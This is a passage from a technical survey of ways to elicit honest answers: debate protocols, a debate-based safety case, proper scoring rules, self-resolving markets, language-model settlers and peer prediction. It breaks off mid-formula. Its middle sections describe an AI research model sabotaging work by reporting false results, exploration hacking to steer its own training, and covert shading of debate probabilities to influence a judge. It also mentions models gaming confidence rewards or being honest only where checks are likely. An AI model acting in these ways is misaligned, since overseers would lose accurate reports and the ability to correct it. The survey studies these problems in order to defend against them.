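Li and colleagues published a protocol in October 2026 that works for the same stable arguments but doesn't require Bob to make the estimates. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states an answer to each, and her answers must together imply the claim. Bob then either shows that the split is too sensitive, and Alice loses immediately, or picks a subclaim at random for the next round. After d rounds, the judge checks the remaining claim.

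Say that Alice defends a statistical assumption on the ground that most published papers support it, and claims that two thirds do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most half of the papers really support it, so at least a sixth of all papers are ones she has misreported. Bob samples from the two thirds she listed as supportive and finds a misreported one with probability of at least

(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

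Bob doesn't need to know which papers she misreported. By contrast, if she claims 50 papers out of 99, a single misreported paper could overturn the majority. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it, and one random pick has only a 2% chance of finding it. Under a limit of ρ = 4, he can win by pointing this out, even if all 50 papers do support the assumption, so an honest Alice has to find a more robust argument or give up the point.

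This depends on the *fractional block sensitivity*, ρ. A set of subclaims is a *sensitive block* if changing Alice's answers to all of them would change the conclusion. Each subclaim gets a weight of zero or more, and the weights in every sensitive block must add up to at least 1. The smallest total weight that meets these conditions is ρ.

If Alice lists 66 papers out of 99, at least 17 of them must be false for the majority to fail, so a weight of 1/17 on each is enough, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. If she lists only 50, each paper is a sensitive block by itself, so each needs a weight of 1 and the total is 50.

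Bob picks subclaims in proportion to these weights. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, her wrong answers form a sensitive block, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. The revised prover-estimator paper shows that an argument is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ, which is why the two protocols work for the same arguments.

Over d rounds, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, this is 1/64, so about 290 debates would catch a false claim 99% of the time. Checking the whole tree would take about 970,000 judgements if each claim split into 99 subclaims.

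This improves on prover-estimator debate in two ways. Bob's method doesn't depend on Alice's strategy, whereas the estimator has to fit his probabilities to the particular Alice he faces. The guarantee also holds for every question, while the estimator's holds only on average, so he could still regularly miss some wrong answers. Li and colleagues call honesty a dominant strategy for both debaters and expect this to make training more stable. The term is slightly loose for Bob, because he would do better to pick the false subclaim than to sample if he could see it. But whatever the other debater does, an honest Alice always wins, and a Bob who follows the rules almost certainly catches any false claim over enough debates.

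In a single debate, though, a lying Alice may still win 63 times out of 64, so the training signal against lying is about as weak as before unless the developers run many debates on each question.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. Suppose that, in the tree of claims, every split has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ. Then a checker who is wrong with probability of at most e needs at least

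(1 − 2e) × ρ^d

judgements of final claims. For ρ = 4, d = 3 and a 1% error rate, that is 63. The reason is that there is always some set of final claims whose reversal would change the answer but which a checker making m judgements looks at with probability of at most m/ρ^d. Unless the checker happens to look there, the true case and the false case appear identical.

The bound applies to the total number of judgements made by Bob and the judge, both of whom can see the whole tree. Doubly-efficient debate can reduce the judge's share to one judgement, but Bob then has to work through the entire tree. The proof assumes that the final claims are all different and treats human judgement as a black box, so a better protocol would have to exploit something about how people judge.

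In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally able models, one of them truthful. Their protocols remove Bob, and the judge questions a single prover and spot-checks its record of human answers. One version needs on the order of 100 checks, provided that the prover has limited computation and the conclusion would survive changes to any 1% of those answers. This robustness is again a form of stability, so an opponent may not be essential when the argument is stable. But, as in doubly-efficient debate, somebody has to write out the whole procedure in advance.

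### From an equilibrium to a trained model

All of these results describe debaters who already play well. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), asks what else a developer would have to show. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. Theirs concerns a model that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. It makes four claims:

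1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the model is wrong in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small after deployment.
4. Errors at that rate can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The theorems support the second claim, and they help with the first by showing that good enough debaters of limited size exist, but they don't show that training will find them. Rewards that stop rising suggest at most a *local* equilibrium, where small changes to either model no longer help but a very different strategy might. A model could also avoid trying some strategies to keep training from reinforcing them. For example, it might withhold a good counterargument to keep people from learning it. This is *exploration hacking*, and Buhl and colleagues say that nobody has a robust way to rule it out. One of their suggestions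 is to hold Alice fixed, train Bob further and see whether her reward falls.

Lechner and colleagues show that learning from the judge's verdicts can fail even without such motives. They construct problems that opposing debaters can never learn but that cooperating debaters learn after a fixed number of mistakes. An opponent who is trying to win may never give the arguments whose verdicts would be most informative.

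Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, made the first attempt to train prover-estimator debate end to end. They used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions about long passages, with stronger models as the judge. They trained the estimator with a proper scoring rule, updating it at every step and the prover at every fifth step. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's behaviour hardly changed. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, subclaims drifted from the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly every claim a probability close to 50%.

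Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient training can learn, but their evidence is too weak to establish this. The models were very small by current standards, the debates were short, and the 8-billion-parameter run stopped after 120 steps. The prover never learned to split claims coherently, so the experiment didn't test whether it would obfuscate. The experiment does show that a correct reward formula gives little help to models that can't yet play the game.

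A theorem alone can't establish the second claim either. Debate is a shortcut for a process too long to carry out, in which the debaters expand every argument and people judge every final claim. Buhl and colleagues point out that this full process might give wrong answers. People may share a bias, some knowledge may not break down into steps, and a prover may use a word in different senses in different subclaims. Cross-examination can catch this change of meaning, but prover-estimator debate can't.

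A model has some freedom in what it says even when its answer is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a debater that wants to win and also to influence what the judge learns about something else. In doubly-efficient debate, it can shade its stated probabilities by amounts too small to make it lose. Halving the shading cuts the hidden information per round to a quarter, but the total grows with the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds restore the original amount. They propose checking for deviations that persist over many rounds, which limits this strategy but gives the judge more work. A research model could do something similar by choosing which true findings to report.

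To support the third claim, Buhl and colleagues would keep training the model after deployment, with debates about its answers and actions. To support the fourth, they would run it in an offline data centre, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and then reset everything. They assume that the model coordinates its remaining errors to do as much harm as possible. If the model takes 1,000 actions in a run and 1% are bad, there are about ten bad actions, so the developer has to show that sabotage would require many more.

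They conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques. The argument also covers only low-stakes settings. If a single action could do serious harm, a low error rate would give little assurance of safety, and retraining afterward would be too late to prevent the harm.

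## Scoring rules and substitutes for a missing outcome

A debater's reward depends on a judge's verdict. If the supervisor will eventually learn the answer, it is simpler to do without a judge, ask an agent for a probability, and pay the agent according to what turns out to be true. A *scoring rule* is a formula for that payment. It is *proper* if reporting their real belief maximizes the agent's expected payment, and *strictly proper* if every other report lowers it.

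Suppose a reviewer reports a probability q that a program has a serious flaw. The two best-known strictly proper rules pay as follows:

| Rule | Payment if the program is flawed | Payment if it is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | ln q | ln(1 − q) |
| Quadratic (Brier) | −(1 − q)² | −q² |

Under both rules, the reviewer earns nothing for a forecast that was certain and right, and loses money on any other. The supervisor can add a fixed fee without changing what the reviewer should report.

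For the quadratic rule, the proof takes one line. A reviewer who believes the probability is p expects to earn

−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the term before it is largest when q = p.

A reviewer who has seen a warning puts the chance of a flaw at 0.4375. Under the logarithmic rule, reporting this gives an average score of 0.4375 × ln 0.4375 + 0.5625 × ln 0.5625, or about −0.69. A reviewer who pretends to have seen nothing reports 0.036 instead and averages about −1.48. Hiding the warning therefore lowers the average score by 0.79 points, whereas it was the reviewer's best choice when the supervisor rewarded agreement.

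Some natural-looking rules are not proper. Suppose the supervisor pays q if the program is flawed and 1 − q if it is sound. After a warning, the reviewer expects 0.4375q + 0.5625(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0, so the reviewer reports no chance of a flaw at all. Training a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one has the same defect, because the model does best to put all its probability on the likeliest answer. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) expects such training to produce overconfident models, and describes a small correction. If the model picks answer a with probability p_a, the reward becomes c_a − p_a, where c_a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average training update is then

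Σ (c_a − p_a) × ∇p_a = −½ ∇ Σ (c_a − p_a)²,

where ∇ stands for the gradient that training follows. The right-hand side is an improvement in the quadratic score.

A model that chooses an answer and then states its confidence can also exploit a scoring rule by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence, which gets a perfect score. Adding one point for a correct answer removes this incentive under the quadratic rule. An answer with probability p of being right then scores p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so the answer most likely to be right has the highest expected score. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains language models with a reward of this form. The logarithmic rule doesn't work as well here, because an answer with a 30% chance of being right would score 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong one would still score zero. *On the effectiveness of reward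 functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models do game the confidence part of such rewards on practical datasets.

### What the guarantee requires

Honesty is a dominant strategy under a proper scoring rule, so one agent is enough. The rule doesn't require a common prior either, because the supervisor never has to know how the agent reached its belief. The agent must be risk-neutral, however, as Lehmann notes. Under a quadratic rule, a risk-averse agent may shade its forecast toward 50% because that makes its payment depend less on the outcome.

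The outcome also has to arrive while the agent still cares about the payment. Lehmann gives the example of a firm that asks an employee how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter. A bankrupt firm won't pay, so the employee does best by reporting a probability of zero. Forecasts of global catastrophes have the same problem.

The agent must not be able to influence the outcome either. On Manifold, a play-money forecasting site, people open markets on whether they will go to the gym or finish a draft. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) points out that the person who opens such a market controls the outcome, usually reports it, and can trade on it. Someone who has bet against going to the gym can win by staying home.

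A reviewer's forecasts can also influence the supervisor's decision. Suppose a reviewer assesses two programs, A and B, and the supervisor ships the one with the lower stated chance of a flaw and scores only that forecast. The reviewer knows that B is broken and thinks A has a 10% chance of a flaw. If the reviewer reports this honestly, the supervisor ships A, and the reviewer scores −0.09 on average under the quadratic rule. If the reviewer instead puts the chance of a flaw at 100% for A and 99% for B, the supervisor ships B, and the reviewer scores almost exactly zero. The reviewer gets a better score by steering the supervisor to the broken program because its outcome is easier to predict.

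*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) reviews what is known about this problem. Ordinary scoring rules fail if the supervisor always takes the option with the best forecast. One fix is to choose at random, giving every option some chance, but this means sometimes shipping the worse program on purpose. Another is to score competing forecasters jointly.

### Checking a random few

If checking every answer is impractical, the supervisor can check a random few. A proper scoring rule stays proper when multiplied by a positive constant, and Lehmann notes that the probability of a check is such a constant. So if the agent gives up nothing by being honest, any nonzero chance of a check is enough to make honesty its best strategy.

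Inspecting a program does cost something. A reviewer who skips the inspection and reports 10% every time expects a logarithmic score of −0.325 per program. One who inspects and reports honestly expects −0.239, an improvement of 0.086. Let c be the share of programs checked, b the dollars paid per point, g the improvement in score, and e the cost of an inspection. Inspecting pays only if

c × b × g > e, or b > e / (c × g).

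So halving the share of checks doubles the payment per point. For an inspection that costs the reviewer $10 of effort:

| Share of programs checked | Dollars per point needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 116 |
| 10% | 1,160 |
| 1% | 11,600 |

The average bill doesn't rise, because the supervisor pays out on fewer programs, but individual payments become extreme. At 1%, an honest reviewer who saw no warning and then gets checked on a flawed program loses 3.33 points, or about $39,000. The quadratic rule at least limits the loss. For a model in training, the variance of the reward grows in proportion to 1/c, so training needs more examples to average out the noise.

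Checks must also be unpredictable. Della Penna shows that if the chance of a check can depend on the report, an adviser can lie wherever that chance is low. A model might also learn to recognise the kinds of question developers can check, and be honest only on those. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility result relies on this possibility.

In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) found that, for a large set of mechanisms, using peer comparison between checks increases the number of checks needed to motivate honest reports. They studied students who grade each other's essays, with teaching assistants regrading a sample. One design pays students for matching the assistant when there is a regrade, and by peer prediction otherwise. A simpler design replaces the peer prediction with a flat fee. It makes honesty a dominant strategy, and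 needs fewer regrades to do so than the first design needs to make honesty the best-paying equilibrium.

Students can see some features of an essay, such as its length or its grammatical mistakes, without reading it properly. If everybody grades on those, their grades agree and peer prediction pays them well. The regrades then have to outweigh that reward, whereas a flat fee gives students nothing to coordinate on. The trusted grades can be noisy, but the supervisor should be careful about paying reviewers just for matching them. In the program example, a reviewer who saw a warning expects an equally skilled trusted reviewer to see one only 36% of the time, so the reviewer would again earn more by writing "clean".

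None of this helps when nobody can ever learn the truth. As c approaches zero, the required payment grows without limit, and at zero no payment works. Checking other questions doesn't help, however many there are, if the agent can tell them apart from the uncheckable ones. For example, a government can check forecasts about the policy it adopts, but it will never observe what the policy it rejected would have done.

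### Scoring early forecasts against late ones

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, replace the missing outcome with a forecast by somebody better informed. Their market works like this:

1. Agents arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and a private signal, and states a new probability.
2. After every forecast, the market stops with a small probability α.
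3. The last k agents receive a flat fee.
4. Everyone before them is paid for improving on the previous forecast, using the final forecast as the standard.

If q_t is an agent's forecast, q_{t−1} the one before it and r the final one, then

payment = r × ln(q_t / q_{t−1}) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q_t) / (1 − q_{t−1})).

If r were 1 or 0, this would be the logarithmic score of the new forecast minus that of the old one, a standard way to run a prediction market with a known outcome. The market can also work through ordinary trading in contracts that pay r dollars at the end instead of one dollar or nothing.

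The final forecaster has to come much later because agents can otherwise gain by misleading their successors. Suppose the market starts at 10%, the first reviewer sees no warning, and only one more reviewer will follow. An honest forecast of 3.6% earns the first reviewer 0.03 points on average. If the first reviewer instead claims a warning and forecasts 44%, the second reviewer believes it, the final forecast averages 28%, and the first reviewer earns 0.08 points.

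The second reviewer has only one signal to use in correcting the lie. If two reviewers follow, the final forecast after a false alarm averages 21%, and lying loses 0.06 points.

Srinivasan and colleagues give a starker example in which the second agent is very poorly informed. The first agent believes 49% but reports 99%, and the second agent follows. The lie scores about −0.06 against that final forecast, while the honest report would have scored −0.69, because two confident forecasts that agree score better than two uncertain ones. Hiding the first report from the second agent doesn't solve the problem, because the first agent then scores best by shading its forecast toward the prior.

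Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- Agents are risk-neutral and reason perfectly by Bayes' rule, and this is common knowledge.
- They share a common prior over the outcome and everybody's signals, which is also common knowledge.
- Different signals lead to different beliefs, so that agents can work out each other's signals from their forecasts.
- Signals are independent of each other given the true answer.
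- No signal is arbitrarily weak or arbitrarily strong.

If k is large enough, honest forecasting is a strict *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, a version of Bayes-Nash equilibrium for games played in sequence. At every point in the game, each agent's strategy is best given its beliefs, and agents update those beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever they can. If k is smaller, agents might gain by lying, but the designer can calculate a limit on how much.

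The required k depends mostly on how much the signals overlap between the two outcomes. For the program reviewers, the overlap is √(0.7 × 0.1) + √(0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.78, where 1 would mean the signals carry no information. Putting their figures into the general bound gives k = 15. Two later reviewers were enough in the example above, but the bound covers every starting point, and two wouldn't have been enough if the market had stood at 1%. A market that stops with probability 1/35 after each forecast would use 35 reviewers on average. Each would have about a 35% chance of being among the last 15 and receiving the flat fee, but none would know when forecasting whether they were in that group.

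Uninformative equilibria still exist, in which everyone repeats the same number, but nobody after the first agent is paid, because repeating a forecast doesn't improve on it. This advantage depends on scoring everyone against the same final forecast. A designer who wants to pay people sooner might instead score each agent against the forecast k places later. If k is even, agents can earn infinite payments by alternating between 0% and 100%, because each one reverses the previous forecast and matches the later one.

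*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) calls this the clearest picture yet of a mechanism with a chance of solving its own elicitation problem, but raises concerns about several of the assumptions, including that traders share a common prior over all signals, don't care about the outcome, and don't affect it with their forecasts. The final trader is also extremely powerful, since that one forecast determines everyone else's payment. For AI models, independence may be the hardest assumption to meet, because fifteen copies of one model reading the same program would not have independent signals.

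Other papers change what settles the market. *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) proposes a play-money market settled by a random draw that comes out "yes" with a probability equal to the final price. For traders who care only about average winnings, this is the same as paying out the final price. The paper argues that such a market can easily reach an equilibrium in which traders share their evidence in a chat and trade as if the truth would settle it. *Evidence Markets* (2026) asks participants to submit evidence and settles the question on that evidence instead of on the last person's belief. Somebody then has to verify the evidence, and the paper warns that the guarantees of peer prediction don't straightforwardly apply when the same people trade and verify.

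### How well these markets have worked

Lehmann finds the evidence for self-resolving markets thin. In a 2020 experiment by Ahlstrom-Vij, people estimated the share of black balls in an urn from their own draws and the market price. Self-resolving markets, which settled at their own closing price, were as accurate as ordinary ones. But participants may not have noticed the difference, since very few passed the comprehension check. An earlier study by Slamka and colleagues, with only 78 participants, compared three self-resolving designs with an ordinary market. The self-resolving markets did slightly worse, and on yes-or-no questions they did no better than chance.

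In a third case, researchers ran a market on which psychology findings would replicate. The replications took too long, so the researchers paid traders according to the final prices, which had predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly. Lehmann doesn't count this in favour of self-resolution, because the traders had believed that real outcomes would settle the market. Srinivasan and colleagues call for empirical tests, and none of these studies tested their payment rule, which gives late agents a flat fee.

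The underlying idea that a well-informed forecast can stand in for the truth has better evidence. Karger and colleagues ran a randomised trial in 2021 with 1,284 people recruited online. They told one group that it would earn the most by predicting the forecasts of *superforecasters*, people with an excellent forecasting record. This group was significantly more accurate than people paid a flat fee. It was slightly less accurate than people scored against real outcomes, but that difference was not statistically significant. Participants probably trusted the superforecasters to be close to the truth. Lehmann questions whether the method would work as well between groups of equal skill, or with experts who hold information the reference group probably lacks.

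### When a language model settles the question

Many answers are text, such as a review or a plan, with no single number to score. A supervisor could have a language model read the reports, decide what to do, later judge how things turned out, and assign the payments. Della Penna's July 2026 paper studies the danger that an agent's report will influence the judgement that determines the agent's payment. For example, a reviewer's text might persuade the model that a flaw is harmless, and the model might then use that text when it grades the reviewer.

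The proposed remedy is *settlement factorization*. Every report may influence the supervisor's decision, but once that decision is fixed, an agent's own report must not influence the verdict used to reward that agent. The verdict could come from hidden tests, an audit or other agents' reports.

Della Penna then calculates the cost of an imperfect separation. Let the *leakage* ε be the largest difference in the probability of any set of verdicts between the process in use and a reference process that never sees the agent's report. If the payment can vary by at most L, then

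advantage of honesty in practice ≥ advantage under the reference process − 2Lε.

The factor of 2 has two sources, each contributing up to Lε. An agent can write a report that shifts the verdict, or pander to a bias the evaluator already has. Suppose a reviewer states only "warning" or "clean", and the supervisor converts this into a forecast and applies the quadratic rule. A false report loses (0.4375 − 0.0357)² ≈ 0.16 points, and L is 1. The theorem therefore guarantees honesty only if the leakage is below about 8 percentage points.

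Larger payments can't fix this. They can outweigh an outside interest, such as a bribe to pass a program, but they increase the reward for manipulation by the same factor as the reward for honesty. Random audits do help, because the leakage falls to (1 − a)ε if the supervisor uses the reference process with probability a. With a leakage of 10 points, the supervisor in the reviewer example needs to audit about 19% of programs.

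When payments depend only on the group's shared verdict and the true state, each agent's report matters only if it tips the verdict, which becomes rare in a large group. In Della Penna's example, the answer combines two hidden facts, each observed by a separate group of agents. If each agent is right 70% of the time, the advantage of honesty is at most 26% of L with five agents per fact, and 3% with 21. Comparing each agent with the majority of the others who observed the same fact keeps the advantage at about 37% of L with 21 agents, as long as the others are honest. The dilution of incentives in large groups doesn't apply to Srinivasan and colleagues' market, which scores each agent's own forecast. Early forecasts in that market do influence the final one, and the long gap between them is meant to reduce this leakage.

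Two separate prompts don't guarantee separation, because the evaluator may still see a summary based on the agent's text or share the first model's biases. Statistical tests can reveal leakage but can't show that it is below a given level, so Della Penna suggests adding calibrated random noise to the evaluation, which limits leakage by design. The noise also reduces the reward for honest reports. The paper is theoretical and only proposes experiments, so it is still unknown how much leakage real language models have in this role.

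Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested how accurately three models could settle questions with public answers, giving them search results for 1,189 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. A confidence-weighted vote of their independent answers was right 83.4% of the time, one percentage point better than the best single model. After the models had read each other's answers and could revise their own, accuracy fell to about 76%. Kota attributes this to models abandoning correct answers after reading confident wrong ones. The models also tended to make the same mistakes, which limits how much voting can improve accuracy. When all three agreed with high confidence, as they did on 47% of the questions, they were right 97.9% of the time, so Kota suggests sending only the remaining questions to people.

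These models were fairly small or old by current standards. A different automated system did better in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), where an expert checked 100 of its decisions and found four errors. But both systems mostly had to find out whether a public event had happened, which is much easier than judging whether a program has a flaw that nobody has found.

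An agent scored against a fallible settler gets the best expected score by forecasting the settler's verdict. If the settler errs at random 17% of the time, a reviewer who sees a 44% chance of a flaw should report 46%, and one who sees a 4% chance should report 19%. The supervisor can reverse this distortion if they know the error rate. But if the settler consistently misses one kind of flaw, the best forecast for a program with that flaw is "sound", and the supervisor cannot tell it from an honest forecast about a sound program.

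## Peer prediction

When no outcome or trusted settler is available, the supervisor can still score a forecast of something that will be seen, which is what another agent reports. Miller and colleagues built their method, published in 2005, on this idea. In the program-review example, it works as follows:

1. Each reviewer reports a signal, "warning" or "clean".
2. The supervisor uses Bayes' rule to turn that report into a forecast of a colleague's report. "Warning" becomes a 36% chance that the colleague reports a warning, and "clean" becomes a 12% chance.
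3. The supervisor scores this forecast against the colleague's actual report, using a proper scoring rule.

With the logarithmic rule, the payments are:

| Reviewer's report | Colleague reports "warning" | Colleague reports "clean" |
|---|---|---|
| "Warning" | ln 0.3625 ≈ −1.01 | ln 0.6375 ≈ −0.45 |
| "Clean" | ln 0.1214 ≈ −2.11 | ln 0.8786 ≈ −0.13 |

If the colleague is honest, a reviewer who saw a warning and reports it earns

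0.3625 × (−1.01) + 0.6375 × (−0.45) ≈ −0.65

on average, and hiding it earns

0.3625 × (−2.11) + 0.6375 × (−0.13) ≈ −0.85.

A reviewer who saw nothing also earns more by saying so, −0.37 instead of −0.52. Under plain agreement payments, a reviewer with a warning to report hid it because the colleague would probably write "clean". The colleague will probably still write "clean" here, but the forecast attached to "warning" already includes that probability.

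Honesty is therefore a strict Bayes-Nash equilibrium. Reviewers don't have to calculate anything, but they have to trust that the supervisor has calculated correctly. The supervisor can scale up the payments to cover the cost of the work. In the example, a reviewer who skips the inspection and writes "clean" averages −0.446, only 0.031 less than an honest reviewer. If an inspection costs $10 of effort, each point must be worth at least $326. That is more than the $116 needed when the supervisor could check every program, because a colleague's report is a noisier standard than the truth.

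### When reviewers disagree with the supervisor's model

The supervisor has to know the figures 10%, 0.7 and 0.1, and the reviewers have to accept them. With the payments above, a reviewer gains by reporting a warning only if they think the chance that the colleague will report one too is above about 23%. A reviewer who thinks that only 1% of programs have a serious flaw puts that chance at 14% even after seeing a warning, so they write "clean".

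Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the figures from past ratings. If reviewers may still disagree with the estimates, the supervisor can ask them for their beliefs about flaw rates, preferably before they see the program, and compute the forecast from those.

Reviewers may also misreport if they know something relevant that they can't enter on the form. In the paper's example, an economist on a mixed panel has her own view of a proposal and some idea of what the computer scientists will think. If she can report only her own view, she may distort it to bring the computed forecast closer to what she expects them to say. The remedy is to ask her for both her view and her prediction of theirs.

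### When everyone writes "clean"

Suppose every reviewer writes "clean" without looking at the program. Each then scores ln 0.8786, or −0.13, every time. A reviewer who writes "warning" when the others write "clean" scores −0.45, so always writing "clean" is an equilibrium. Reviewers score higher this way than by reporting honestly, which averages −0.42, but the supervisor learns nothing. Always writing "warning" is also an equilibrium, but each reviewer scores only −1.01.

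A different scoring rule wouldn't solve this. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, cite a 2005 proof by Jurca and Faltings for two agents, one question and two possible answers. In that case, any payment rule that is based only on the agents' answers and makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more. For reviewers to report both signals honestly, matching a colleague's report has to pay more than contradicting it, whatever the colleague reports. Honest reviewers sometimes disagree and get the lower payments, so on average they earn less than reviewers who always give the same answer, the one that pays more when matched.

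With at least three reviewers, the supervisor can balance the budget by charging each reviewer the score of another. Miller and colleagues point out that the group then can't gain by colluding, because everyone nets zero whether they all write "clean" or are all honest. But honest reviewers still have to inspect the programs, so the lazy equilibrium remains more attractive. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) modifies the method so that honesty generally pays more than every other equilibrium, but the supervisor still has to know the full common prior.

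Shnayder and colleagues describe the experimental literature as divided on whether people actually find the bad equilibria. They consider a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues compelling evidence that people do, but Faltings and colleagues saw no sign of it in an experiment the same year. The second experiment offered many possible answers, which makes it harder for participants to settle on the same one.

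According to *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025), a supervisor who doesn't know the signal structure in advance can either ask the agents about it, as the Bayesian truth serum does by collecting forecasts of others' answers, or ask many similar questions.

### Comparing answers across questions

Dasgupta and Ghosh showed in 2013 that several similar questions can also make the uninformative equilibria unprofitable. Two reviewers inspect at least three programs between them, including at least one that both inspect. The supervisor secretly picks a shared program, and then two other programs, one from each reviewer's pile. Both reviewers earn

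payment = (1 if they agree on the shared program) − (1 if their reports on the two different programs match).

Two honest reviewers' reports on the same program match 79.6% of the time. Their reports on two different programs match 73.1% of the time, because most reports are "clean". The average payment for honesty is the difference, about 0.065. If both reviewers always write "clean", their reports match in both comparisons, and they earn 1 − 1 = 0. A lone reviewer who always writes "clean" also averages zero against an honest colleague.

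Reviewers don't know which comparison a report will enter, so the expected score for a report is the probability that the colleague says the same, given what the reviewer saw, minus the probability that the colleague says it in general. After seeing a warning, a reviewer who writes "warning" has an expected score of 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20, and one who writes "clean" has an expected score of 0.64 − 0.84 = −0.20. The subtraction removes the advantage "clean" had from being common. The supervisor doesn't need to know the flaw rate or the reviewers' error rates, only that their signals are positively related.

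It is still an equilibrium for both reviewers to always write "clean", because if one does so, the other earns zero on average whatever they report. But both would earn more on average if they were both honest.

The two could also swap the labels, writing "clean" for every warning and "warning" for everything else. Their reports would match as often as before, so they would still earn 0.065. Shnayder and colleagues call a mechanism *strongly truthful* if honesty by both agents pays more than any other pair of strategies, except when both use the same relabelling. They don't worry much about relabelling, since it takes coordination and gains the agents nothing. *Carrot and Stick* (2024), which designs payments for comparisons between two items, notes that a mechanism can't tell relabelling from honesty without further knowledge of how common each signal is. In the program example, a supervisor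 who knows that most programs are sound would notice the swap, because 84% of reports would be warnings.

### Answers that resemble each other

With more than two possible answers, rewarding exact matches can fail. For each pair of answers i and j, let

Δ(i, j) = P(one agent sees i and the other sees j) − P(i) × P(j).

Δ(i, j) is positive if seeing i makes it more likely that the colleague sees j. When the supervisor rewards only exact matches, honest agents earn the sum of the diagonal entries, Δ(1, 1) + Δ(2, 2) and so on. Suppose two people grade essays from 1 to 5, and when one thinks an essay deserves a 1, the other is more likely than usual to think it deserves a 2. If both report 1 whenever they think the grade is 1 or 2, their reports are less informative, but they earn more because they also collect the positive entries Δ(1, 2) and Δ(2, 1).

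The payment is safe from this if one rater seeing a signal makes it less likely that another rater saw any different signal. Shnayder and colleagues checked this condition on 104 grading questions from online courses, using 325,523 assessments. It held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of the questions with more than three.

The *correlated agreement* mechanism counts two reports as matching whenever Δ is positive for that pair, so a 1 and a 2 would match. An honest grader's expected score is then the sum of all the positive entries in Δ. Any other strategy only changes which entries are added up, so it can't score higher. Constant answers have an expected score of zero, because each row of Δ adds up to zero.

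The drawback is that the supervisor no longer pays for some distinctions. If "ape" and "monkey" match the same set of answers, an agent who writes "ape" for both earns as much as an honest one. Correlated agreement is therefore only *informed truthful* in general, which means that no pair of strategies pays more than honesty and strategies that ignore the signal pay strictly less. It was strongly truthful for about half of the 104 questions, setting aside some relabellings. Shnayder and colleagues prove that for certain signal distributions, no mechanism of this kind can be strongly truthful, even if its designer knows the whole distribution.

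The supervisor needs to know only the signs of Δ. If they are unknown, the supervisor can split the questions into two halves and use the signs estimated from each half to set the payments for the other. The guarantee then becomes approximate. With n possible answers and a tolerance of ε, the number of questions required is proportional to n³/ε². Going from two possible answers to five multiplies it by about 16, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by four.

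### Paying for information

Kong and Schoenebeck put these mechanisms into one framework in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016). They pay each agent the *mutual information* between that agent's reports and a colleague's. A common measure of it is

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) × ln[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))],

where the sum covers every pair of reports. It is zero if the reports are independent, and it grows with what one report reveals about the other.

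A reviewer's report can reveal something about a colleague's report only through the reviewer's own signal. So distorting the signal, or adding noise to it, can't increase the mutual information. For the program reviewers:

| What one reviewer does while the other is honest | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 0.024 |
| Reports only half of the warnings, at random | 0.011 |
| Always writes "clean" | 0 |
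| Swaps the two labels | 0.024 |

The mutual information of 0.024 is also the difference, allowing for rounding, between two average payments under the original method's logarithmic rule. A forecaster who always gives a 16% chance of a warning averages −0.440, and an honest reviewer averages −0.415. Paying only for this improvement removes the reward for being predictable, which caused the always-"clean" problem. The Dasgupta–Ghosh payment of 0.065 is a similar measure, based on differences between probabilities instead of logarithms.

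This argument gives a stronger guarantee than an equilibrium. An agent can't gain by distorting its answers, whatever strategy the colleague uses, so honesty is a dominant strategy. A flat fee would also meet that condition, because an agent's answers wouldn't affect its payment. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) therefore also requires honesty to pay strictly more than uninformative answers if the colleague is honest.

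Mutual information is difficult to measure from a limited number of reports. In a small sample, random answers will look slightly related by chance, and the estimate can't be negative, so random answers earn a positive reward on average. The exact guarantee needs an infinite number of questions. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) treats the estimation as a machine learning problem, which reduces the number of questions needed but gives only an approximate guarantee.

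### The determinant mechanism

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, got round this with a measure that a handful of questions can estimate without bias. Put the probabilities of every pair of reports into a square table. The measure is the size of the table's determinant. For the program reviewers, that is

0.058 × 0.738 − 0.102 × 0.102 = 0.0324,

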